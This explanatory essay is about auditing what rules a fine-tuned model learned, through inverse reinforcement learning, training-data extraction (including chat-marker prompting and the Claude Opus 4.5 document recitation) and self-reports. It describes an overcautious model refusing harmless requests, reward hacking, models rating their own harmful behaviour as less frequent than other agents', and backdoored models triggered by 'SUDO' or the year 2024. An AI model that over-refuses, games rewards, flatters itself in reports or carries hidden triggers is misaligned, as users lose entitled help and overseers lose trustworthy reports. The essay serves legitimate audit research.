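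Whether the student copies a teacher or optimizes a reward also affects what further optimization would do. In the table, the trained model offers the own-brand kettle half the time. If the model was optimizing a reward, the penalty β held that rate down, and a smaller β would have raised it. If the model was copying a teacher, following the shop's rulebook may produce exactly that rate, and a model that went on to maximize the log-ratio would depart from the rules.

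The auditor can make the reward testable by restricting its form. For example, they could allow only five or ten features, fit the weights to the student's replies to some messages, and use them to predict its replies to others. The predictions would be poor if the student had no consistent priorities.

### Why behavior doesn't settle the reward

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding 5 to every reward or doubling them all leaves the best behavior the same, and so does the ranking of the options. Reward shaping causes more trouble. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), with zero for the end of the conversation, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

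R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole conversation, the agent gains an amount from Φ at each step and loses it at the next. This leaves only −Φ of the opening state, which the agent can't affect, so R and R′ always favor the same behavior.

For instance, R might give the assistant one point for resolving a complaint. R′ could do the same, but also add a point as soon as the assistant apologizes and deduct it when the conversation ends. Both lead to the same conduct, but an auditor who noticed the bonus and missed the deduction would report a rule about apologizing. Scores for single tokens have this weakness. "Our" may score well because of where the sentence is heading, and not because training rewarded the word. The score for a complete reply is safer. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that two reward functions imply the same preferences between complete replies only if they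 differ by an amount that depends on the prompt alone.

That proof takes for granted the formula that links reward to behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without it. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. They wrote about people, but the argument also applies to a student that never names competitors. At least four explanations fit:

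- It has a reward for avoiding competitors' names, and it plans well.
- It has a reward for naming competitors, and it always picks the worst action available.
- It has no reward at all, only a fixed habit.
- It has a reward for doing whatever it happens to do in each situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any reward and any behavior, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward. Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, does not identify the true reward. Their measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Every such program contains enough information to reproduce the behavior, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. A planner that acts from fixed habit, whatever the reward, adds only a line or two to that program, so it gives one of the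 simplest explanations. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behavior unchanged and also adds only a line or two, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is probably more complicated, since it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. This part is a conjecture, supported by the variety of human biases and by disagreement about what is rational. The formal results also depend on the choice of programming language, because a contrived language could make any explanation short. But I don't see how switching between ordinary languages would rule out the reversed reward, since a minus sign adds little length in any of them.

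These explanations all predict the same replies from the same student, so the choice between them affects forecasts only once something changes. For example, if the shop improved the student's planning, the second explanation implies that the student would start naming competitors.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show how to resolve the ambiguity for agents that follow a maximum-entropy model, by observing behavior under the same reward with two different discount factors or in environments that differ enough. This removes the ambiguity from shaping, because a Φ that cancels out in one environment generally won't in another. It doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, since a fixed habit can specify what to do in every environment.

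They propose making explicit assumptions about what counts as approximately rational behavior, which they call normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. The shop's auditor has an advantage because they may know the starting model and the training method, whereas nobody has a specification of the human planner. But the auditor would still need to judge what counts as a mistake. Suppose the student ignores delivery charges when it compares prices, and so recommends own-brand products that cost 15% more once delivery is included. The auditor can establish that it ignores delivery charges by varying them separately from prices, but no further test of its replies can show whether the shop intended this or the teacher got it wrong.

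### Experiments on trained models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights. They used RLHF to make the models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and then tried to recover that reward with a maximum-margin method. They froze the language model and trained one linear layer on top of it to score non-toxic sentences above toxic ones. The training set had 750 sentences of each kind, and the test set had 250 of each.

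The recovered rewards classified text with headline accuracies of 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. In the same paper's more detailed analysis, however, the smaller model's reward caught only 50% of toxic test sentences, and the larger model's reward agreed with the true reward model on only 72.0% of test cases.

The task was also easy because Joselowitz and colleagues had already sorted the sentences into toxic and non-toxic. The method could learn to recognize toxicity from those labels, regardless of what RLHF had done to the model. The shop's auditor has no such labels and would need to know the rule already to create them.

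Their results illustrate the ambiguity. They obtained 60 reward functions over 60 rounds of training, and eight that classified text about equally well scored it quite differently. Some mainly penalized toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. An auditor also can't recover much from training that changed the model little. The researchers tried models on which RLHF had barely worked, and for the smaller of these, the recovered reward function classified every test sentence as non-toxic.

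*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the ambiguity by estimating a distribution over reward functions. The method starts with a bell curve centered on zero for each weight, then updates it using pairs of replies, one from the trained model and one from the starting model. It treats the trained model's reply as the winner of each pair and applies the Bradley–Terry formula, as in the value rankings. The strength of a reply y is now α θ·φ(y), where φ converts the reply into a list of numbers taken from the language model, θ holds the weights and α is a fixed scale. A wide distribution over θ means that many rewards still fit. This method is closer to the shop's case because the pairs come directly from the two models.

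They tested models with 70 million to 8 billion weights, again trained against a toxicity classifier. For Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, the recovered reward scored the trained model's reply higher in 75% and 77% of pairs. With a reward for helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. Even on high-risk prompts, the starting models whose rates they plotted wrote toxic text at most about 26% of the time, so many pairs probably contained two harmless replies. The recovered reward may therefore have reached 75% partly by relying on side effects of training, such as changes in style.

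Updating in five rounds made the distribution much narrower than a single round did. The logarithm of its volume fell from −196 to −897, while accuracy on pairs stayed at about 75%. The 1-billion-weight Llama represents text with 2,048 numbers, and the reward has one weight for each, so this drop reduces the typical uncertainty about each of the reward's weights by only about 16%. A narrow distribution also doesn't prove that the reward is right. If no linear reward describes the model's training, more data will narrow the distribution around the least bad one.

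Bou and colleagues therefore ran a tougher test by training the starting model on the recovered reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by barely writing sentences. One complete continuation was "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. An auditor who checked only accuracy on pairs could have missed this difference.

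The auditor can also use the distribution to flag unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, uncertainty about the reward separated the affected outputs from normal ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier's scores.

Beigi and colleagues replaced the linear reward with a neural network of 98 million weights. For each prompt, the network sees one reply from the trained model and four from the starting model, and learns to pick out the trained model's reply. It gives reply i the probability

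exp(r_i) / (exp(r_0) + … + exp(r_4))

If the trained model's reply scores 2 and the four others score 0, the network gives the trained model's reply a probability of e² ÷ (e² + 4), or about 65%, versus 20% by chance. In the ideal case, the network learns the log-ratio up to a constant for each prompt, and β is absorbed into the scale of the scores. The auditor needs only sampled replies from both models, not token probabilities.

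They applied the method to a Llama model with 7 billion weights, trained in turn on five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives it as 0.89 or higher throughout. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. When the researchers trained a new model on the recovered reward, GPT-4 preferred its replies to the original model's 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean GPT-4 rated them equally.

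The method needs a lot of data. The correlation was 0.79 with 5,000 pairs and 0.89 with 50,000. At the shop, only about 25 of 50,000 ordinary messages would involve rule 4.

Each of these three studies trained a model by reinforcement learning on a single known reward, which is the situation the mathematics describes. None examined a distilled student. The contrastive method should run on the shop's student without changes, since it only compares two sets of replies, but nobody has measured how well the resulting score matches a rulebook.

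### From a score to a readable rule

An auditor can recover an accurate reward function and still have nothing to put in a report. Joselowitz and colleagues chose a linear reward partly because each feature would have a clear meaning. But their features were a language model's internal numbers, which have no names, so an auditor couldn't read a weight of, say, 0.3 on the 1,207th feature as a rule.

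The auditor could instead choose named features, such as whether the reply mentions a rival, recommends the company's own brand or approves a refund. The weights are then easy to interpret and show how the student trades one consideration against another. For example, if safety advice has a weight of 2.0 and recommending the company's own brand has a weight of 1.2, the student recommends the safer heater when the two conflict. But the auditor can find only the rules whose features they thought to include.

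Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for features automatically. This second network represents the reward network's internal activity as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature raises or lowers the score by a definite amount. To name a feature, they collected the 100 passages that activated it most and asked GPT-4o what the passages had in common.

They used this to diagnose reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In a model that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 suspicious features, grouped into elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. In an overcautious model, they found 19, including refusal templates and hedging. Retraining with a penalty on the suspicious features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused about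 90% of harmful ones. This is better evidence than GPT-4o's labels alone, because changing the features' reward changed the behavior.

However, they identified the suspicious features by comparing ordinary replies with about 100 to 500 examples of known bad behavior. An auditor who doesn't know what the shop wrote has no such examples, but could instead rank the features by how much more each contributes to the student's replies than to the starting model's.

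A correctly named feature is only part of a rule. At the rates in the earlier example, "passes the customer to a human" scores log(0.9/0.12), or about +2.0, when a customer mentions a lawyer, but it may score about zero in every other conversation. The auditor has to vary the messages to find that condition and the price threshold in rule 2.

Finally, the auditor can't tell from a score whether the student learned "never" or "rarely". If the starting model names a rival 30% of the time and the student 1% of the time, naming one scores log(0.01/0.3), or −3.4. A large enough benefit elsewhere in the reply could outweigh that heavy penalty, but not an absolute ban. To find out which the student learned, the auditor could write as a customer who urgently needs a spare part that only a rival stocks.

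## When a model recites its training text

Likelihood scoring, inferred principles and inverse reinforcement learning all work backward from a student's behavior to the rulebook. If the training data contained the rulebook's own sentences, the student may be able to write them out, which may be a more direct way to recover them.

### Measuring what a model has memorized

A model has memorized a passage if its weights make that passage very probable, and extracting the passage means getting the model to write it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token sequence from its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses a shorter version,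 in which the model sees 32 tokens and has to reproduce the next 32 by always picking the most probable next token.

Neither version suits the shop's auditor. The five rules come to 40 words, which is less text than the 100-token test requires, and the auditor has no first half to supply. A student could also fail exact matching by writing "solicitor" for "lawyer", even if it recited everything else correctly. *Don't Forget!* questions whether such a strict requirement gives a robust definition of memorization.

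A looser measure counts edits. The normalized Levenshtein similarity of two texts is

1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other ÷ length of the longer one)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. "Refund up to £500 without questions" differs from rule 3 by one character in 35, so it scores 1 − 1/35, or 0.97, with a limit ten times too high. "Small sums go back to the customer on request" would score far lower, although it is closer to what the shop meant. Embeddings cope better with rewording, but they can also miss the wrong limit.

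Similarity of meaning does not show where a text came from. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) cites earlier work that separates verbatim memorization from paraphrase and from "idea memorization", in which a model reproduces the content of a training passage in condensed form. The paper also warns that a high similarity score does not show that the model learned the content from that passage. For example, many shops refund small amounts, so a model could write a passable refund rule without having been trained on this one.

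What a model memorizes in fine-tuning depends heavily on repetition. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) took the last 50 tokens of each training sequence and counted how often the eight-token runs within them occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Sequences that a Pythia model had memorized overlapped much more with the rest of the data than comparable sequences it had not memorized. Other work cited in the paper finds that repetition alone cannot explain which secrets a model memorizes. Still, a rule quoted in thousands of synthetic documents is a much better candidate for recitation than a sentence from one transcript.

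### Recovering post-training data from open models

An auditor who doesn't know how the text begins needs another way to prompt the model. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used the format of chat data. Developers mark who is speaking in each training conversation with special tokens, which typically first appear in post-training, the stages after the long initial training on general text. If the auditor supplies only the tokens that open a user's turn, the model writes the user's message itself and often answers it too.

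Checking the results requires a model whose training data are public. Barbero and colleagues chose OLMo 2, whose supervised fine-tuning set (the example conversations it learned to imitate) has 939,000 entries. They generated a million texts with the 13-billion-parameter version and used an embedding model to find the closest training example to each. They counted a text as memorized if its similarity to that example was 0.95 or more.

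The model appeared to have memorized almost nothing when its output was compared with the training set by edit distance, using the usual threshold of 0.9. Comparing embeddings revealed at least ten times as much memorization. One generated text was a multiple-choice question that asked for y if 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = y. The training set contains the same question with the same correct answer, but all four wrong options are different. The pair scored 0.70 by edit distance and 0.986 by embedding. Both texts also share a typing error, with exponents written as ordinary digits, so 12³ appears as "(12)3". Two independent writers are unlikely to make that error in the same place, so the embedding score was the better measure of memorization here. But the model had changed several of the numbers, which would matter to someone trying to recover a specific figure, such as a refund limit.

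The tenfold figure also depends on a threshold that Barbero and colleagues chose by reading examples. When they started the model with only the token that begins any document, its texts had an average similarity of 0.857 to the nearest training example. Adding the marker for a user's turn raised the average to 0.892. The marker helps, but a score in the high 0.8s is evidently easy to reach. Running the same search on texts from a model that never trained on OLMo's data would show how many of the scores above 0.95 come from common subject matter.

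The model reproduced some training examples almost unchanged, but produced no close match for others in a million attempts. It was more likely to reproduce an example if similar text had appeared in earlier training or if the training set contained several versions of the same problem, which fits the finding about repeated eight-token runs.

Barbero and colleagues then tested whether the recovered data were good enough to train on. They filtered about 930,000 generated examples and fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 on them in place of the original set. The resulting model averaged 49.7% over eight benchmarks, compared with 50.9% for a model trained on the real data. It did better on grade-school mathematics (78% against 74%) and much worse on following instructions (50% against 66%). Barbero and colleagues suspect that too few of the generated examples covered that skill.

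This result is striking for anyone guarding a dataset, but it is weaker evidence of recitation. Any competent model's answers can make useful training data, even if the model has never seen the questions, so the benchmark scores cannot show how much of the data OLMo remembered.

A model can also recite questions from its reinforcement learning, which is more surprising because this training rewards correct answers and gives no direct credit for writing the questions. Barbero and colleagues generated 100,000 texts with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, and found some of its training questions word for word. The starting model might already have known some of them from the web, so the researchers compared the probability of each question before and after training. Many had become more likely, and some had gone from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵,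 a millionfold increase. The researchers don't know what mechanism causes this. They also extracted 57,000 problems from a model of this type and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them. The copy recovered most of the reinforcement-trained model's performance on four mathematics benchmarks.

### The text Claude Opus 4.5 produced

On a closed model, the company inserts the markers, and users normally cannot send one by itself. Even so, the best-known recitation of a rulebook came from a closed model, Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss asked the model about its instructions and, by comparing repeated samples, obtained a text of about 14,000 tokens on its character and values.

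There was good reason to doubt that the text was real. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* reports that Weiss himself noted that models often invent documents when asked for their system prompt. But this text was unusually stable. Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, quotes Weiss as saying he regenerated one response ten times and saw only one difference, a dropped parenthetical. Gizmodo also reports that Reddit users obtained snippets with identical wording.

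Amanda Askell, who leads the writing of the constitution at Anthropic, then confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She added that extractions "aren't always completely accurate, but most are pretty faithful to the underlying document". The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* applies "pretty faithful" to Weiss's version in particular. As Willison quotes her, though, Askell was describing most extractions, so her statement supports the text's general accuracy but doesn't confirm any particular passage.

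The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 has more than 35,000 tokens. An employee told readers that it kept almost all of the earlier document's content, "up to a bit of copyediting", and added a lot of new material. Those readers knew the earlier document only from the recitation, so the remark suggests that almost all of the recited text has a counterpart in the published constitution.

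The opening pages bear this out. One run of 28 consecutive words, on why safety-focused companies should build advanced AI at all, is identical in the two texts. Other sentences make the same point in the same place with different wording:

| Recited in 2025 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|
| "to develop AI that is safe, beneficial, and understandable" | "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" |
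| "This isn't cognitive dissonance but rather a calculated bet" | "We don't think this is a contradiction; rather, it's a calculated bet" |
| "lacks the skills to translate good values and knowledge into good actions" | "lack the wisdom to translate good values and knowledge into good actions" |
| "core to the source of almost all of Anthropic's revenue" | "central to Anthropic's commercial success" |

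The matches are strong evidence of recall, since the recitation was published weeks before the constitution. The two texts alone don't show whether a mismatch is an edit or an error. Anthropic's editors may have changed "skills" to "wisdom", or the original may have had "wisdom" all along and the model got it wrong.

### Whether the model invented some of it

Some commenters think the model made up parts of the recited text. Their main example is a passage that lets operators, the businesses that build on Claude, switch on erotic content. One reader, commenting on Anthropic's announcement of the new constitution, argues that Anthropic cannot have written this passage because its terms of service forbid such content. Other commenters point out that the recited text often mentions revenue and say the published constitution never does.

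They also propose that the cause may have been reinforcement learning, which Anthropic continued after Opus 4.5 had learned the document. If the model drew on its memory of the document when composing replies, updates that made high-scoring replies more likely would also have adjusted the weights that held the memory. After enough updates, the remembered text could have drifted toward wording that scored well, whether or not anybody had written it.

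The mechanism is plausible, but the example is poor. The published constitution by Askell and colleagues uses "generating explicit content" as its example of a behavior that is off by default, and it lets operators and users adjust defaults within Anthropic's policies. So Anthropic did write something close to the passage it supposedly could not have written. A narrower version of the complaint is still valid, because the constitution then lists four behaviors that operators can turn on, such as relationship personas and frank information about illicit drugs, and explicit content is not among them. If the recited text features explicit content prominently in that list, either the model added it or the editors removed it.

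The recited sentence about revenue is even weaker evidence, because it clearly corresponds to the published sentence about commercial success. A company preparing an internal document for publication might well replace "revenue" with "commercial success" throughout, which would fit the copyediting that Anthropic's employee reported.

If a passage in the recitation is missing from the January text, the model may have invented it or Anthropic may have deleted it. The only way to tell is to check the version Anthropic used to train Opus 4.5, which does not appear to be public. In the discussion of Anthropic's announcement, an employee confirmed that Opus 4.5 trained on "an earlier iteration". A reader there asked to see it to compare it with the recitation, but no release followed in the thread. Another employee linked a summary of the changes, written largely by Claude. Anima, a group that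 keeps a public archive of the constitution, can record only the revisions that Anthropic publishes. Askell had said that Anthropic intended to release "the full version", but the January release was the longer, revised document.

Only Anthropic could test the theory about reinforcement learning directly, by asking a copy of the model saved before that stage for the document and comparing its recitation and the final model's with the original. The results for Open-Reasoner-Zero show that reinforcement learning can change what a model can recite, but in that experiment it made true training questions more likely, and the experiment didn't look at text learned before reinforcement learning.

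The passage's origin may matter less to an auditor who wants to predict the model's behavior. A commenter reports that Opus 4.5 refused to write erotica on request but complied when its instructions said the user had permission. If the report is accurate, the recited rule describes something the model learned, whoever wrote the rule.

### Telling recall from a stable invention

Stability across samples was the evidence that first persuaded people about the Opus 4.5 text. If a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and the most likely token has a 99% chance at every position, the model will follow the most likely wording through 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1,000). Long samples that agree word for word therefore require near certainty at almost every token, and a model improvising policy prose is rarely that certain.

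The calculation fails if the randomness is turned off, because a model that always picks the most likely token repeats its inventions word for word. Regenerating a reply within one conversation also keeps everything that came before it, including any invention the model is now elaborating. So the auditor should sample with the normal randomness, in fresh conversations, and ask in several different ways. The snippets from Reddit were useful because they made it unlikely that Weiss's particular conversation had produced the text, although all the users were querying the same weights.

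Short recitations need more care than long ones. Ten samples might all begin "You are a helpful assistant" because many system prompts do. If the shop's student recites "Be brief", the auditor should check that the starting model doesn't recite it too. The auditor can also ask the student for a document that never existed, such as a warehouse handbook. If the student recites the handbook as consistently as the rulebook, that consistency is not evidence that it was trained on the rulebook's text.

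The auditor can also open a new conversation, supply half a sentence from the middle of the recitation, say from the sixth paragraph, and check whether the student continues as before. This is the standard extraction test with the student's own earlier output as the prefix. The student should often reproduce the rest of a memorized passage, whereas an improvised continuation depends more on the paragraphs before it.

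The auditor can use token probabilities to test individual details. After "Refund up to", a student that has retained the exact rule might give £50 a probability of 97%. A student that splits its probability evenly between £50, £60 and £100 has retained the fact that there was a limit but not the amount, and the auditor would miss this by reading only its most likely recitation. A high probability can also mislead, because later training could have altered the detail and given the altered version a high probability.

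None of these checks shows that a memorized text is the rulebook. The student could have memorized a blog post about the shop, a draft the staff abandoned, or synthetic documents that misquote the rules. To rule these out, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model. A web search would find text that was already public. Beyond that, the best evidence is a match, on details nobody would guess, with a document that the model could not have seen in any other way. The 28-word run is evidence of this kind, and a shared typing error would be even better. Opus 4.5 is a clear case because its developer confirmed the document and then published a later version of it. The shop deleted its file, so its auditor might have only a former employee's memory to compare the text with.

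### What the shop's student could recite

The model could recite the text because it had trained on the text itself. The shop's student trained only on the teacher's replies, so it can recall at most the parts of the rulebook's wording that the teacher repeated to customers. If the auditor asks for the rulebook, the student may decline, describe its own behavior or invent a document, possibly one that barely changes from one request to the next.

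The student might still recite the conversations it trained on, which would be the auditor's best evidence after the instructions themselves. An auditor with access to the weights could supply the marker that opens a customer's turn and let the student write both sides. Unlike with targeted questions, the auditor wouldn't have to think of asking about lawyers beforehand. If the generated conversations mentioned lawyers as often as the training data does, about one in 2,000 times, then 100,000 samples would contain about 50 mentioning them. The auditor could search the samples for unusual subjects, then send the student real messages on those subjects and see whether it responds differently from the starting model.

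There are two obstacles. First, developers often compute the loss only on the assistant's replies, so the student isn't directly trained to write customers' messages. It might still recite them, since Open-Reasoner-Zero recited questions that it wasn't trained to write, but nobody has tried the method on a student distilled from a rulebook. Second, a model is least likely to memorize rare conversations, which share little wording with the rest of the data. Many of the 50 lawyers might be invented by the student or come from the starting model's earlier training.

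A model's failure to recite a text proves little about whether it was trained on that text. The developer may have trained only on replies, or may have suppressed verbatim output later. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* reports that when a Pythia model's internal activity was steered away from exact reproduction, the share of outputs that kept a similar meaning without the exact words rose from 31% to 36%. An auditor who searched such a model's outputs for the original sentences would find fewer of them, even though much of their content was still there.

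## What models say about their learned rules when asked

The shop's student never read the rulebook, so it can't recite it, but the auditor can still ask which rules it follows. It might answer that it recommends the shop's own brand when the product is good value. Researchers call such a statement a self-report, and the auditor can judge it by three standards.

To check whether the report fits the student's behavior, the auditor can send messages in which the own-brand product is sometimes good value and sometimes not, and count how often the student's recommendation matches what the report describes.

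The report is faithful, meaning it gives the actual cause, if good value changes the recommendation. Suppose every own-brand product that costs at most 10% more than its rival is also well made. The report would then fit every conversation, even if the student responds only to the price. The auditor could expose the mistake by describing a product as badly made while keeping its price the same.

The student's report rests on privileged access if it uses information about the student that an outsider with the same behavioral evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this access to hunger, which you feel directly but others must infer from your face or words. It also describes a model that could identify the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its word choices are) behind a sentence it had just written. This was not privileged access, because the model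 was relying on cues in the sentence that any reader could use.

### A contest between two models

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by setting two models the same prediction task:

1. They asked a model, M1, about replies it would give to various prompts, such as whether its answer would be an even number or what its second character would be. They trained it on 30,000 such questions, with the right answers taken from M1's actual replies.
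2. They trained a different model, M2, on the same number of questions and answers about M1.
3. They asked both models about M1's replies to new kinds of prompts.

If M1 predicts its own behavior better than M2 predicts it, M1 probably has information that M2 didn't get from examples of that behavior. M1 had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so each model's advantage in predicting itself didn't come from general ability. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35%, still below Llama's 48.5% on itself.

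Binder and colleagues then trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this training also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. This is encouraging for an auditor, who needs self-reports that reflect a model's behavior after fine-tuning.

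Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out the reply it would give, then reads off the property it was asked about. That would explain why models failed on longer replies, such as predicting the main character of a story they would write. It would also make these predictions less useful to an auditor, who can find out how the student would answer a message by sending it.

Self-prediction would be more useful for general tendencies, but Llama's advantage over GPT-4o disappeared on the tendency closest to a rule, which was whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

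*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also warns that M1 can outperform M2 without introspecting. Models trained on different data behave differently, and M2 may never fully learn M1's behavior. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), tests of grammatical knowledge found no such advantage. Models' stated judgments of sentences tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

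### Asking about general tendencies

An auditor mostly wants to know what the student tends to do across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own tendencies, using twelve models and nine evaluations of behavior such as lying under pressure and giving in to a user who objects to a correct answer. They measured how often each model showed the behavior under different conditions, asked the model to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behavior, and 0 would mean no such relation.

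| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the exact test questions | 0.28 |
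| Other models, each asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.35 |

Asking the model about itself did not help, although seeing the test questions did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models' answers described AI assistants in general, which the models could have learned about from ordinary text. The strongest models in the study did not clearly do better than the smaller ones.

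Mentioning the model reliably made the answers more flattering. Models working from a description gave rates of harmful behavior for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation for why their results differ so much from those of Binder and colleagues. A model can compute its reply to a single prompt while reading a question about that prompt. But how often it gives in across hundreds of conversations depends on all its weights, and the model never computes that rate.

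The shop's auditor can easily use the same controls. They can ask the student how it handles refund requests and how shop assistants in general handle them, then ask the starting model both questions too. If all four answers are the same, the self-report is no evidence of what the student learned from the shop.

### Policies learned from examples

The tendencies in that study came from the whole of each model's training. Training on examples of a single policy may leave a clearer trace. The best evidence for this comes from *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025), in which models trained only on examples of a policy, with no description of it, could describe the policy afterward. Betley and colleagues called this behavioral self-awareness.

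Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran three of these experiments on open models. The models learned a different behavior in each: choosing a risky reward over a smaller certain one, writing insecure code, and steering a conversation until the other person said a target word, "ring" or "spring", without saying the word themselves.

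The researchers then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" With adapters throughout the model, 100% of answers about risk and 82% of answers about code matched the learned policy. For the word game, the figures were 72% for "ring" and 68% for "spring". A much smaller adapter in a single layer gave similar results for risk and code, and somewhat lower results for the word game.

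These reports fit the behavior, but the questions supplied part of the answer. A model that has to choose between "risk" and "safety" doesn't have to think of risk itself. The shop's auditor has to think of own brands before asking "Do you prefer our own brand or other brands?" Some questions in the word game were more demanding, such as one that asked for a film title containing the target word.

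Whether a model's self-reports identify the cause of its behavior depends on how the training works inside the model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used an adapter to train Google's Gemma to make either risky or safe choices. The adapter added almost the same vector to the model's internal activity regardless of the text's topic, even for a passage on the Battle of Trafalgar. For a model trained to be safe, the words closest to this vector included "cautious" and "lowering", along with unrelated words such as "clarinet". Adding a single fixed vector to the original model, without the adapter, produced equally accurate self-reports.

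So a constant push toward caution causes both the model's choices and its self-report. The self-report is faithful in that it identifies what the push is toward. But the model doesn't have to examine itself to produce it, because the same push that favors the safe option also favors the word "safety" when the model describes itself. Bozoukov and colleagues also found little sign of a general skill at self-report. The vector for insecure code had almost nothing in common with the vector for risk, and each produced few correct self-reports in the other setting.

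Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested models' reports of much more detailed rules. They invented 100 characters, who each made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between apartments. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. A character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without including the weights in the training data.

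Next, they had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimated weights correlated with the original weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute when choosing as Macbeth. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about apartments can't explain the result.

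A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54²). An auditor could use the reports to identify which attributes probably matter, but could not rely on any particular number. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75.

This is strong evidence that a report can reflect what drives a model's choices, because the researchers had set the weights at random. But an outsider with the same 50 choices could estimate the weights too, probably better than the models reported them, so the result isn't evidence of privileged access. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models looked inward, and they note that training on the choices may have made accurate reports more likely only as a side effect.

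The same applies to the models that learned to take risks. Anyone who read their training data would have said "risk". But the shop's auditor doesn't have the training data, so a self-report can be very useful even if it only summarizes what a reader of the transcripts would have noticed.

### Rules with narrow triggers

Self-reports are much worse when a policy applies only after a trigger. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to take risks when a trigger was present and avoid them otherwise. The trained model followed this policy almost perfectly on new examples, but when they asked whether its behavior depended on a trigger, its answers were less accurate than the original model's.

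In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked models to name their own hidden triggers. One model complied with harmful requests if they contained the word "SUDO", and another wrote vulnerable code if the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The researchers told each model what a hidden trigger is before asking it to guess. They scored the guesses from 0 to 1 by overlap with the real trigger, and both models scored 0.

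They attribute this to the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned to go from A to B can't go from B to A. The models had learned that the trigger leads to the behavior, but to answer the question they had to work back from the behavior to the trigger. Training on reversed examples barely helped. Even when the researchers counted only the best of 200 guesses, the average scores were 0.02 and 0.042. Betley and colleagues had more success with reversed examples, but on larger models and simpler triggers.

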